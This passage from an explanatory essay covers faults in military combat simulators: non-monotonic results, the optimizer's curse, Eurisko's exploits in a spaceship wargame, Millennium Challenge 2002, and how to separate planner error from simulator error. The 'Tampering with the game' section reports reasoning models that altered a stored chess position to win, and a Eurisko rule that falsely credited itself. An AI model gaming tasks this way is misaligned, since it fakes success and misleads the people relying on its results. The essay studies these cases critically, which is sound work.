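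Lucas and Turkes conclude that it doesn't matter which basic law an analyst uses, because with the right coefficients they all give about the same result. This is reasonable advice for reproducing Kursk but bad advice for a planner deciding whether to divide the enemy, since that plan wins under the square law and has no value under the linear law. Two simulators can therefore match the past equally well, or equally badly, and still recommend different plans.

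### The 1991 Gulf War

Before the 1991 war against Iraq, several widely reported forecasts, some from formal models and others from judgement, predicted thousands of American deaths. Just under 150 Americans died in action, so these forecasts were too high by a factor of more than ten. Davis and Blumenthal, who finished their paper in February 1991, complained that the models in use the previous November dealt almost entirely with American forces on the defensive, although the United States was by then considering an attack.

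One wrong input could produce an error this large. In the square-law example, Blue loses 800 of its 1,000 units if each Red unit is 1.5 times as effective as a Blue one, but about 33 if each Red unit is only a tenth as effective. After the war, an analyst could therefore match the real result by lowering the figure for Iraqi effectiveness. That match wouldn't show that the figure had been the problem, because the models may also have left out mass surrender or assumed that the Americans would attack the strongest defences head-on.

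On February 26, 1991, American armoured cavalry lost very few vehicles while destroying a much larger number of Iraqi ones near a map line called 73 Easting. Analysts later reconstructed the battle in unusual detail, and the political scientist Stephen Biddle used simulated variants of it to look for the cause of the low losses. Some variants removed particular American technologies, and in others the Iraqis avoided particular mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. He argued in *International Security* in 1996 that neither American technology nor Iraqi mistakes alone could explain the low losses, and that the technology was so deadly because Iraqi mistakes exposed their forces to it.

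A reconstructed battle is a better starting point than an invented one because the simulator's output can be checked against at least one known result. But nobody fought the variants, so if the simulator is wrong about the performance of well-prepared troops, matching the real battle wouldn't reveal the error. Biddle's argument is more convincing because it fits what military historians know about training and tactics from other wars. The Dupuy Institute, in summarising his work on theories of combat, traces the use of Lanchester's equations to the view that the side with better weapons has the advantage. If the effectiveness of those weapons depends on skill, a simulator needs data on skill, which is harder to measure than the range of a gun.

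### When reinforcements lose a battle

Modellers often concede that their simulators can't forecast losses but say they can still show which of two options is better. The 1997 journal version of *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* points out that this claim requires results to be monotonic, meaning that adding forces to one side never makes its result worse. Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), in the original RAND report, showed that a very simple combat model can break this rule over wide ranges of inputs. This happened because the model, like many others of its kind, had a side decide whether to send reinforcements based on the state of the battle.

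An invented example shows how this can happen. Blue starts with about 1,000 soldiers and faces 2,000 Red soldiers. Each day, Blue loses one soldier for every ten Red soldiers, and Red loses one for every five Blue soldiers. If Blue has 800 or fewer soldiers at the end of a day, it calls up a reserve of 800, who miss the next day's fighting and join the day after. Blue retreats if it falls below 500 soldiers, and Red retreats if it falls below 1,000.

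| Blue starts with | After day 1 | After day 2 | After day 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800, calls the reserve | 620 | 1,256, with the reserve | Red retreats on day 5 |
| 1,010 | 810 | 630, calls the reserve | 467 | Blue retreats on day 3 |
| 1,200 | 1,000 | 824 | 668, calls the reserve | Red retreats on day 5 |

Adding ten soldiers to Blue's force makes it lose a battle it would otherwise win. The extra soldiers keep Blue's strength on the first evening just above 800, the threshold for calling the reserve, so Blue calls it a day later, and by then it can't hold out. With 200 extra soldiers, Blue is strong enough to win despite the delay.

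In the model of Dewar and colleagues, the winner changes far more often. Vinyard mapped the winner for many combinations of Blue and Red starting strengths. When Blue has 900 troops, the map looks sensible, with Red winning once it has about 2,800. When Blue has 450, the winner switches back and forth many times as Red grows from 700 to 1,800. Vinyard then varied nine pairs of inputs, such as the two sides' reinforcement delays, and drew 16 maps for each pair with the other inputs at different settings. Of the 144 maps, 78 contained reversals, including every map for reinforcement delays but none for the thresholds at which a side withdraws.

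Dewar and colleagues reported that larger and more complex models can also produce reversals. In a model with thousands of inputs, analysts may never test the settings where a reversal occurs. A planner that tries a very large number of plans is more likely to find one, and will keep the plan if the reversal raises its score.

A reversal isn't always a fault, because more troops can really hurt an army, for example by blocking the only road. To check whether it is one, an analyst can start by following the two simulated battles step by step until they diverge. In the example, they diverge on the first evening because the program checks Blue's strength once a day. The analyst can then change details that have no counterpart in the real world. If the program checked Blue's strength continuously, ten extra soldiers would delay the call by little more than an hour, and Blue would win from all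 three starting strengths. The reversal would then be an artefact of the daily check. But if Blue's real commander decides about reserves only after reading a daily report, the same delay could happen in a real battle, and the reversal would not be a fault. The analyst therefore needs to know how commanders actually decide.

Another check is to vary the inputs slightly at random and run each case many times. The result then becomes a probability of winning, and a reversal that depends on an exact number of soldiers usually fades. Vinyard found that randomising the rates at which the sides destroyed each other reduced his measure of reversals by four orders of magnitude on average, but randomising some other inputs increased it a hundredfold. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, warns that where randomness is added, and how much, can substantially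 change the results. Analysts should therefore base both choices on what is uncertain in the world. If they keep adjusting the randomness until the map looks smooth, they may hide a real effect as well as false ones.

### The base of sand

The faults described so far would be easier to correct if analysts had better evidence about combat. Davis and Blumenthal, who were building and using combat models themselves, argued that analysts lacked this evidence and that many American models therefore stood on "a base of sand". The Defense Department spent heavily on lists of enemy units and on faster computers, but little on finding out whether its assumptions about fighting were true.

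Some of the assumptions contradicted history. Detailed models predicted loss rates far higher than any army had ever suffered. Large exercises used maps that averaged the terrain in each area, so officers wrongly concluded that they couldn't cross some passable regions. The models also understated the effects of surprise and rapid movement, which led officers to believe, wrongly, that attacks fail without a big advantage in numbers.

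Official studies also had unresolved disagreements. In 1989, as NATO considered reducing its forces, policymakers asked how few divisions could hold the front line in Europe. Analysts gave answers ranging from 15 to 45, and at first did not mention the uncertainty or acknowledge that they disagreed.

Davis and Blumenthal thought that sponsors made the problem worse by preferring detailed models. More detail requires more inputs, and small errors in them can multiply. Suppose a model calculates a missile's chance of destroying a target by multiplying the chances of five steps, from detecting the target to penetrating its armour. If each estimate is 10 percent too high, the result is 61 percent too high. A cruder model that took the overall success rate from test firings could be more accurate, although it wouldn't show which step to improve.

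The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) quotes an earlier RAND study, from 1975, which made a similar complaint and called for moving talent from building models to empirical research. The Dupuy paper argues that the problem remains, though the institute has an interest here because it sells historical research of this kind. In 2018 Alt, Morey and Larimer published an article in the journal *Phalanx* that was partly a rebuttal, as the Dupuy Institute notes. Davis and Blumenthal's examples come from Cold War models and can't show how good today's are. Their point about evidence still applies to any simulator of a war between major powers, because so few of the weapons have been used against each other in battle.

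They wanted the military to keep using models, but wanted analysts to use them to explore possibilities rather than as "answer machines". They also proposed a new office to sponsor historical research, experiments and comparisons between models.

### Whether more computation helps

*Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) replies to critics who say the U.S. Naval War College should use computers more, now that they are far faster than in 1991. These critics argue that the college ignores modern data science, and that computer models would make the results of its games more valid than rulings by a panel of experts would. Their argument has some force, because human umpires can be inconsistent and can't work out in their heads which of several hundred radars would detect which ships.

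Compton and colleagues, who all work at the college, reply that greater precision often adds nothing to a wargame. If an umpire rules that a carrier survives a missile attack, the players can ask why and argue. If a computer gives the same ruling, people tend to accept it (automation bias), even though the assumptions behind it may be hidden in the code. Players may also try to beat the program instead of the enemy. The same worries apply when a language model is the umpire.

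Compton and colleagues compare good umpires with badly explained models, but the models' explanations can be improved. An umpire's stated reasons may not be the real ones, and nobody can rerun an umpire's judgement a thousand times with one assumption changed. Compton and colleagues still see a use for models, which they think work best where physics decides the result, such as whether a sensor can detect a ship. They also suggest modelling likely engagements before a game, so that umpires can look up the odds.

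The college tried this approach in Global 21, the game described earlier, which ran for nine days of 20 hours each. Virtual Wizard, the set of simulation tools that tracked ships, handled a selected group of them, while people continued to judge much of the game. Compton and colleagues report that the software improved the fidelity of this part of the game. They don't compare it with real detections, so this is an informed opinion rather than a measured result.

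The improvement was expensive because the college needed more computers, secure networks, space and specialists. The game also needed people with both technical and military knowledge, since a technician who can run a model may not notice that its output makes no military sense, and an officer who would notice may be unable to correct the model. Compton and colleagues conclude that the expense is justified when a research question depends on outcomes that human umpires can't credibly produce, but that this approach shouldn't be the default. They add that the people who run wargames can't validate the models alone. The communities that own the weapons and write the tactics have to keep the data current.

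Poor data also limited the software that analysed the game. The staff gave the game's records to MAGE, an AI system from the Air Force Wargaming Institute, and to several language models. These tools could summarise individual files accurately but still fail to show what had happened across the game, and they did not consistently identify important events. Compton and colleagues attribute part of this to the records, in which umpires had described the same engagement from several viewpoints and referred to ships variously by hull number, name or three-letter code. They recommend giving every unit one identifier and recording the time and reason for each decision, which would also help human analysts.

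Extra computation can make a simulator more useful, depending on how people use it. Running the 1,000-against-800 battle a million times with Red's effectiveness wrongly set at 1.5 would not correct the error. Using the same computer time to try values from 1.4 to 1.7 would show that Blue wins below 1.5625 and loses above it. If all values in that range are equally likely, Blue has about a 54 percent chance of winning. The commander would also learn that the outcome depends on Red's effectiveness, and could send scouts to assess Red's troops before ordering the attack.

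## Plans that succeed by exploiting the simulator

A simulator exploit is a plan that succeeds only because of a fault in the simulator's structure, data or rules. People find exploits too, but a program can try far more plans. When thousands of plans are tried against a single set of values, the highest-scoring plan may rank first because of an error, and a commander may trust it too much. Trying a range of values for Red's effectiveness helps the commander learn how much to trust a recommended attack.

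### Why planning finds faults

Part of the problem is statistical. Suppose every available plan is truly worth 0.5, and the simulator's estimate of each plan is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimates are right on average, but the planner chooses the plan with the highest estimate, which is usually one that the simulator has overrated. The best-looking of 10 plans will appear to be worth about 0.65, the best of 100 about 0.75 and the best of 1,000 about 0.82. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

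Searching does help when some plans are better than others. If the plans' true values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the errors are as before, the best-looking of 10 plans appears to be worth 0.67 but is really worth about 0.53. The best-looking of 1,000 appears to be worth 0.86 but is really worth about 0.57. Searching 1,000 plans instead of 10 therefore raises the apparent value by 0.19 and the real value by only 0.04.

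Running the chosen plan again with new random numbers can remove errors that come from luck in a few simulated battles, but not errors that come from faults in the simulator.

A search can also find faults that ordinary users would almost never encounter. Suppose a fault inflates the score of one plan in 1,000. A staff that tests five plans has about a 0.5 percent chance of including an affected one. A program that tests 10,000 plans will include about ten, and will recommend one of them if the fault raises their scores enough. A program that improves its plans step by step may need fewer attempts, because when the fault slightly raises a plan's score, the program tries variations on that plan.

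Faults that make good plans look bad are harder to notice. The planner drops those plans, and nobody sees them.

### Eurisko's fleet

In July 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, won the American championship of Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame about battles between spaceships. He had never played the game before, and his program Eurisko had helped to design his fleet. *EURISKO* (1983) describes the win.

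Each player had a trillion credits to spend on up to 100 ships, under rules that filled more than 100 pages. Fleet design decided most battles, and tactics mattered little. Lenat gave Eurisko 146 concepts from the game, such as weapons and types of damage, and a starting fleet of about twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had concluded from their own computer model that this kind of fleet was the best possible.

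Eurisko made random changes to the fleet and simulated battles between the variants. After each battle it compared the winner with the loser and proposed general rules that would have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles and used the ones that held up to guide its next changes. It simulated some 10,000 battles in total, according to the journalist George Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984).

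The final fleet had 96 ships. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons instead of a big gun. In the first exchange of fire in a typical tournament battle, Lenat lost about 15 ships and his opponent lost about 5 of his 20. After four exchanges, Lenat had 46 ships left and his opponent had one.

Some of the fleet's features made sense only because of quirks in the rules:

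- A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which did no harm.
- Most of the ships carried a single laser that was useless in combat but absorbed damage. A player in a 1995 online discussion, Munn, Clark and colleagues, in *HG Starships*, explained that the rules let defenders choose which system of a given type to lose.
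- In one simulated battle, the only survivor on one side was a lifeboat that no enemy weapon could hit. Eurisko then included a tiny ship of this kind on purpose, along with another ship designed to destroy any that an opponent might bring.

Lenat won the final because of the tiny ship. He told his opponent that if his own fleet began to lose, he would leave only that ship in the front line while he withdrew and repaired the rest, in effect restarting the battle. He could repeat this until he was winning. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

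### The runner-up

The opponent in that final had also brought heavily armoured, clumsy ships with few large weapons. Lenat reports that this fleet was similar to his own but less extreme, with neither a tiny ship nor anything that could hit one. The runner-up probably did not copy the design, since nobody connected with Eurisko had played any practice rounds.

Two fleets of this strange design finished first and second under the game's own rules, which is good evidence that the design was not a planner error and that any fault lay in the rules. The result doesn't prove that Eurisko found the best possible fleet. One player in the 1995 discussion thought that someone who knew Eurisko's likely design could have built a fleet to beat it.

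Other players had noticed the quirks too. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft from early 1982, says that armoured "rocks" with nuclear missiles had won the first year's tournaments, rather than the sleek ships many people expected (Housman, 1982). Housman complained that designers bought extra weapons only to absorb hits, that some ships were impossible to hit, and that repairs were unrealistically fast. Some games had run for more than 400 turns without a result.

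### The second win

The organisers changed the rules for 1982. For example, they banned repairs during battle, which made the tiny ship almost worthless. According to Johnson, Lenat said the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament. But Eurisko had kept some general lessons, including that the best value for a design feature was usually just short of the limit. It won again with a fleet made up mainly of very fast ships with no armour, the reverse of its first fleet.

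Lenat wrote that the new rules had opened up a different set of useful combinations. Fixing the known loopholes had therefore left others that a search could find. Johnson reports that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won in 1983, and he did not enter.

How much credit Eurisko deserves is uncertain. Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit and the program 40 percent. The program ran for about 1,300 hours in all, and after every 12 hours or so Lenat read its results, removed rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He said the program had come up with all the innovative designs, but that neither of them could have won alone. This account of who did what comes from Lenat himself, since Johnson relied on his paper and an interview. The two victories are stronger evidence about the game's rules than about what Eurisko could have done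 without him.

Lenat called most of the findings "unrealistic loopholes" and didn't claim to have learned how to design a navy. He thought the game's lack of realism had made it a promising choice, because human players were applying ideas from real warfare and had left many legal designs unexplored.

The fleet also had a weakness that would be severe in a war but didn't matter in the tournament, where each battle stood alone. A player pointed out in the 1995 discussion that none of its ships could travel between stars without external fuel tanks. An enemy could have shot the tanks off, withdrawn and waited 30 days for the fleet to run out of fuel. This part of the fleet's success came from an error in the objective, which more realistic combat rules would not have fixed.

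### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known military dispute of this kind involved a human commander in a 2002 experiment. According to the *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, more than 13,500 American service members took part in the experiment, which combined live forces with computer simulations at 25 locations. Blue represented American forces in 2007, and Red represented a rogue commander in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red and struck Blue's fleet first.

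Nate Jones of the Washington Post writes that the attack destroyed 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, within ten minutes. The organisers then "refloated" the ships, restricted Red's tactics and continued the exercise until Blue won. Some people remember the strike as proof that cheap weapons can defeat an expensive navy, while others attribute the result to flaws in the simulation.

Van Riper gave his account in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a report that was then secret. Jones requested its release while working at the National Security Archive, the research group that later announced its declassification (National Security Archive, 2024). The organisers gave their side in a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). General Kernan led the command that ran the experiment,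 and Major General Cash directed its work on new concepts. The table sorts the main influences that the three men described.

| Influence on the result | Where it came from | Side it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Red sent sensitive orders by courier and used light signals to launch aircraft | Red's plan | Red |
| Blue's staff didn't foresee the strike | Blue's planning | Red |
| Blue's ships were close to shore | Sea lanes for the live exercise | Red |
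| Organisers had switched off some of the ships' self-defences | Simulation | Red |
| Blue's missiles couldn't shoot down air-launched missiles | Simulation | Red |
| Blue fired 67 more interceptors than it could have owned by 2007 | Scenario data | Blue |
| Red couldn't attack Blue's forces while they deployed | Exercise rules | Blue |

The surprise came from Red's plan and Blue's failure to anticipate it, not from any fault in the missile defences. Van Riper rehearsed the strike the day before Blue's ultimatum expired, with about two-thirds of the aircraft, and Blue didn't react. An intelligence summary from earlier in July had described Red's training as consistent with a simultaneous attack on a valuable American ship. Cash, who could see both sides, knew before the attack that Blue's staff had missed it. He conceded that the new intelligence method, which was supposed to let Blue anticipate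 such moves, had "obviously" failed.

The number of ships lost is much less certain. Van Riper's report distinguishes ships destroyed from ships put out of action, so "sunk" may be too strong for some of the 19. The control group, which umpired the experiment, ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper objected that the group had worked backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue. But Kernan agreed with a reporter that Red had sunk the fleet.

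Van Riper's report also covers the fault that stopped Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience discounted every hit by those missiles and concluded that Blue would have lost one fewer ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, so by this count the fault barely affected the result.

Kernan described two further problems that this recount didn't address. The first was that the live ships had to stay in designated training lanes, and the simulation moved its own ships to match. This put them within sight of the shore, when the navy would normally have kept them over the horizon. The second was that the ships' simulated self-defences ran on a model designed for combat on the open sea. When the organisers added commercial ships and aircraft, the defences attacked them, so the organisers switched the defences off. Kernan thought this might explain the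 losses to cruise missiles, but he hadn't yet looked into it. He and Van Riper may have been describing the same fault in the defences or two different ones.

The recount is therefore good evidence about one fault, but it can't show how many ships would have survived if they had been farther out with their defences on. Red's plan did achieve surprise, but an unknown share of the damage resulted from the conditions of the exercise.

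Blue's later victory is even weaker evidence. Van Riper reports that from July 29 the exercise director sent orders directly to Red's forces, bypassing him. One message ordered Red's units to switch on their radars and absorb the expected Blue strikes. Red was also told to script the surrender of two islands, because Blue couldn't gather enough force to attack all four it wanted. Van Riper gave three possible explanations for that shortage without saying which he believed. Red may have been too strong from the start, Blue's intelligence method may have failed to help it concentrate its forces, or the simulation may have left Red with troops it should have lost.

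Kernan defended the restrictions, saying, for instance, that the live landings couldn't wait for Red to run out of defences because the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. He denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* reports, however, that his command acknowledged in its review that it had limited Red's freedom so that Blue would win. Refloating the fleet was a reasonable way to keep 13,500 people training, but Blue's success against an opponent who had to switch on his radars can't show that its new methods work.

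The simulation could also have made a good plan look bad. Exercise staff who estimated the effect of Blue's attacks on Red's communications believed Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. Van Riper had arranged to use couriers to avoid interception. If nobody had corrected the staff, they would have credited Blue with intelligence it couldn't have obtained, and Red's precautions would have looked useless.

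### Tampering with the game

Lenat and Van Riper both played the games they were given, but a planner with access to the computer that runs the game may be able to change the game itself. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Palisade Research (2025) told language models to win at chess against a much stronger program. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting, sometimes altered the stored position of the pieces instead of trying to win by legal moves.

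Eurisko had a small fault of the same kind. Johnson describes a rule that the program generated, whose value score kept rising even though it did nothing useful. The rule found the highest-rated new concepts and listed itself as their creator, so Eurisko credited it for them.

The crew of 101 was legal under the rules that every player had agreed to, even if those rules were unrealistic. Editing the position in chess breaks the rules, and works only because the software doesn't enforce them. Most people asked to win a game of chess would understand that moving the pieces while the opponent isn't looking doesn't count. The chess models could be defended on the grounds that they were told to win and the testers had left the position where a model could change it. That is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of chess skill, since a win by tampering doesn't show how well the model plays.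 But a military user would want to know whether a planner that can't win a simulated battle will edit the list of enemy losses.

Testers can prevent much of this by keeping the game state on a separate machine that accepts only legal moves. They still have to look for exploits within the rules, which a legality check won't detect.

### Discovery or exploit

A plan is an exploit if it would stop working once the rule it relies on was made realistic. Relying on a rule isn't enough to make it one, because every plan that wins in a simulator relies on some of its rules. For example, if a crew hit killed a tenth of the people on board, the first hit on a crew of 101 would leave about 91, too few to run a ship that needs 99. Carrying the two extra people was therefore an exploit. The threat in the 1981 final, which depended on repairing ships during a battle, was also an exploit.

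Eurisko's choice of many small missile ships is a less clear example of exploiting the simulator. The original rules unrealistically gave every launcher unlimited missiles that weighed nothing. Housman proposed limiting launchers in the smaller mounts, which fired one missile per turn, to ten missiles each. But Lenat's typical battle ended after five exchanges of fire, so this limit alone would probably have made little difference. Players in the 1995 discussion disagreed about what the fleet's success meant. One suspected that it would have lost under another group's more sensible rules, but nobody reported testing this.

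As these cases show, one plan can contain both discoveries and exploits. A tester should change the questionable rules one at a time and then together, and record how much of the plan's advantage remains after each change. The tester should also let both sides plan again under the changed rules, because a fleet that still wins with limited missiles may no longer be the best available, and opponents may find a reply that was pointless under the old rules.

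Deciding what is realistic is harder. In the earlier missile example, the escorts can stop 24 missiles, so the salvo of 40 fails if jammers divert half of it. If the jammers diverted only one missile in ten, 36 would arrive and 12 would hit. The plan looks like an exploit under the first estimate and a sound idea under the second. When nobody knows the true figure, the tester can at least find the diversion rate at which the plan stops working. Here that is 40 percent, since 24 missiles would then arrive and the escorts would stop them all.

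Some people would reply that an exploit can expose a real weakness, so the organisers of a wargame shouldn't dismiss one just for depending on a fault. Millennium Challenge supports this. Kernan said that real defences, unlike the simulated ones, wouldn't attack commercial traffic. But in 1988 the crew of an American cruiser, the *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Crews in those waters risk either firing too soon or waiting too long, and an enemy who attacks from among merchant ships can take advantage of that.

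The organisers had exaggerated this difficulty by switching the defences off, so the strike doesn't show how much an enemy would really gain. It does suggest asking how many incoming missiles a crew would recognise in time among airliners and merchant ships. The navy could study this without another exercise on that scale by testing real crews on simulated radar screens crowded with such traffic.

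## Separating planner error from simulator error

Testing real crews on crowded radar screens would help the navy correct its simulator, but it wouldn't help a planner that had overlooked better plans in the existing simulator. Correcting either the planner or the simulator takes time and money, so a tester needs to know how much each contributed to a bad result.

### Dividing the loss

For any plan x, let S(x) be its value in the simulator and W(x) its value in the world. Call the planner's choice c, the model-optimal plan m and the best plan in the world b. The world regret of the choice is W(b) − W(c), the real value lost by choosing c instead of b. Adding and subtracting W(m) divides this loss in two:

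W(b) − W(c) = [W(b) − W(m)] + [W(m) − W(c)].

The first bracket is the simulator's share of the loss, which comes from following the model-optimal plan m instead of b, the plan that works best in the world. It is never negative, because no plan does better there than b. The second bracket is the planner's share, which is the real value of m minus that of the plan the planner chose. It can be negative, because a planner that fails to find m may choose a plan that works better in the world.

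Suppose that in the convoy game Red tosses a coin to decide which road to ambush. The convoy's chance of getting through is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 by the north road and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60 by the south road. Blue can now also send the convoy by river. The simulator is right about both roads but gives the river a 0.95 chance, when the real chance is 0.10. The table compares a perfect planner with a poor one that goes north.

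| Planner | Route | Value in simulator | Value in world | Simulator's share | Planner's share | World regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | River | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Poor | North | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0.05 |

In the simulator, the poor planner's choice scored 0.40 lower than the perfect planner's, which is a serious planner error. In the real world, that error kept the convoy off the river. A tester who saw only the real results would count about 10 arrivals per 100 convoys for the perfect planner and 55 for the poor one. The tester would probably replace the perfect planner and leave the simulator's fault uncorrected.

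Improving the poor planner by giving it more search would also have a confusing effect. Its world regret would first fall to zero, when it found the south road, and then rise to 0.50, when it found the river.

### How large the loss can be

A tester who knows roughly how accurate the simulator is can put a limit on the loss. Suppose S(x) and W(x) differ by at most e for any plan, and the planner's choice scores within d of the best score in the simulator. Then

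W(b) ≤ S(b) + e ≤ S(m) + e ≤ S(c) + d + e ≤ W(c) + d + 2e.

The simulator scores b, the plan that does best in the world, at most e below its true value. The model-optimal plan scores at least as high in the simulator as b, and the planner's choice scores at most d below the model-optimal plan. The simulator scores the planner's choice at most e above its true value. World regret is therefore at most 2e + d. For example, if a perfect planner (d = 0) uses a simulator whose scores are never off by more than 0.03, Blue loses at most 0.06 compared with playing b.

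In the river case e is 0.85, so the limit is 1.70, which rules nothing out because no choice in this game can lose more than 1. A simulator can be accurate about thousands of plans and still have a large e because it badly overrates one, and a thorough planner is likely to find that plan.

The same reasoning shows when errors are harmless. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that a perfect planner will always choose the best plan if its real lead over the second-best is more than 2e. The same is true if the chosen plan's lead in the simulator, which a tester can see, is more than 2e. With only the two roads available, south leads north by 0.05, so the choice is certain to be right only if e is below 0.025.

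Estimating e is difficult. Builders can sometimes check one step of a simulation, such as whether a radar detects a ship, but a plan has many steps and the errors add up. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning*, connected the two in a result they called the Simulation Lemma. It covers simulators that move from one situation to the next with fixed probabilities and award a payoff in each. If every probability and payoff is close enough to the truth, the total payoff of any strategy over T steps will be within ε of its real total. The lemma asks for an accuracy proportional to

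(ε / (N × T × G))²,

where N is the number of possible situations and G is the largest possible total payoff. Doubling the number of steps therefore requires individual steps to be at least four times as accurate.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) showed that the usual form of the lemma overstates how wrong the value of a long plan can be. Suppose a simulator sends 1 percent of the probability to the wrong next situation at every step, and each step counts 1 percent less than the one before. The usual form allows a plan's value to be wrong by 99 percent of the maximum possible value, but the exact limit is about 50 percent. The older proofs give a higher limit because they keep adding new errors to simulated histories that have already gone wrong, which counts some of the probability more than once. The paper also proved the 2e part of the limit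 above, for a planner that finds the model-optimal strategy.

*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma in which simulator errors count only in proportion to how often the strategy, when run in the simulator, reaches the situations where they occur. A tester can therefore list the situations that a proposed plan passes through and check those first. For the river plan, this means checking the river's depth before the condition of the roads. But these checks limit only the error in the chosen plan's value, so a better plan that nobody has thought to check may still score too low in the simulator.

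### Accurate simulators that choose badly

A simulator can have small errors on average and still mislead a planner. Suppose one simulator underrates both roads by 0.20, giving 0.35 for north and 0.40 for south. A planner using it still picks south, the right road, because an error that all plans share doesn't change their order. Another simulator is wrong by only 0.03 on each road, but it overrates north and underrates south, giving 0.58 and 0.57, so the planner picks north.

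This matters most for learned simulators, which learn from records of past actions and their results. They are trained to predict accurately, but the user wants good plans. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this difference and measured its effects in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 simulators of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a running robot, and had a planner use each one. They found no clear relation between the planner's results and a simulator's accuracy over the full range of situations, but the results did tend to rise with accuracy measured only on records of expert play.

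They then took one cart simulator and adjusted only its last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters, to make the planner do worse. The planner's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the simulator's predictions became slightly more accurate by the standard measure. Because this change was designed to hurt the planner, few accidental errors of the same size would do as much damage.

Lambert and colleagues found that giving more weight to situations near the best course of action helped when training data were scarce. This requires already knowing the best course of action, which is what most applications are trying to find. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) instead trains the simulator and the strategy together on a single objective, which discourages the strategy from entering situations where the simulator's predictions look unrealistic. *A Unified View on Solving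 Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys such proposals and sorts them into categories. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that the Simulation Lemma's limit cannot be tightened any further, so improvement has to come from changing what simulators are trained to do.

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) separates the error that all candidate actions share from the error in the differences between them. In the simulator it examined most closely, shared error made up 62 to 89 percent of the initial error. One training change reduced the total error on long predictions but increased the error in the differences relative to the size of those differences. Developers who tracked only total error would have thought the simulator had improved.

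Testers can make the same mistake with hand-written military simulators if they check only whether total losses match those of past battles.

### Searching harder in the same simulator

The easiest check on the planner, as with an unexpected move, is to run a longer search or a different search program in the same simulator. If the new search finds a plan with a higher score, the planner's error was at least the difference between the two scores. If it doesn't, either the original plan was close to model-optimal or both searches missed a better one.

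A tester who already knows a plan that works can tell planner error from simulator error more directly by scoring that plan in the simulator. If it outscores everything the planner tried, the planner's search failed. If it scores worse than the failed plan, searching longer won't help, because the simulator ranks the two plans in the wrong order.

In *Search or Scoring?* (2026), Jia, Liu and colleagues used this test on planners that control simulated robots from camera images. The planners choose actions with a learned simulator, which predicts the result of each plan and measures how far that result is from a picture of the goal. In one task, pushing a T-shaped block into position, the planner failed on 20 of 64 development problems. In 17 of those failures, the simulator gave the known solution a better score than any of the planner's 900 recorded attempts.

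On the Metaworld tasks, which include opening a door, the result was the opposite. The learned simulator never scored the known solution better than the planner's own attempts. To check whether the scoring rule was to blame, Jia and colleagues applied it to the real final picture, and it gave a success a better score than a failure 94 percent of the time. When they applied it to the predicted picture, it did so only 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, so the problem was the simulator's predictions rather than the rule.

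Making the search four times larger improved real outcomes only where the test had attributed failures to search, and the improvement was clear for just one of the two learned simulators used there. The diagnosis depended on the simulator as well as the task. Storing the block-pushing simulators' numbers less precisely changed most of the failures from search failures to scoring failures.

### Failures that no planner could avoid

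A planner may fail because the situation was hopeless. If Blue has 20 missiles and the escorts can stop 24, no firing plan scores a hit. The testing method in *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts a failure as a planner bug only if some other planner would have done better from the same position.

They applied it to neural networks trained to solve planning puzzles. Their program made random moves from starting positions the networks could solve, then had the networks continue from the resulting positions. In MatchingBlocksworld and Floortile, which have dead ends, only 1.1 percent and 4.6 percent, respectively, of the positions where the networks failed were solvable. Counting every failure as a network error would therefore have been wrong in most cases. In six other puzzles, where the effects of a move can always be reversed, every failure was a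 network error.

For the puzzles with dead ends, Steinmetz and colleagues wrote special programs to decide which positions were solvable. In harder problems, this can be as difficult as planning itself. They proved that a tester cannot confirm a bug just by estimating how good a result might be, but has to show that a better result is achievable. Their quick method tried alternative moves up to two steps ahead and then let the network take over again. It found 98 percent of the avoidable failures in a transport puzzle but only 20 percent in a puzzle about visiting every location, so the planner may still be at fault when a search finds no better plan.

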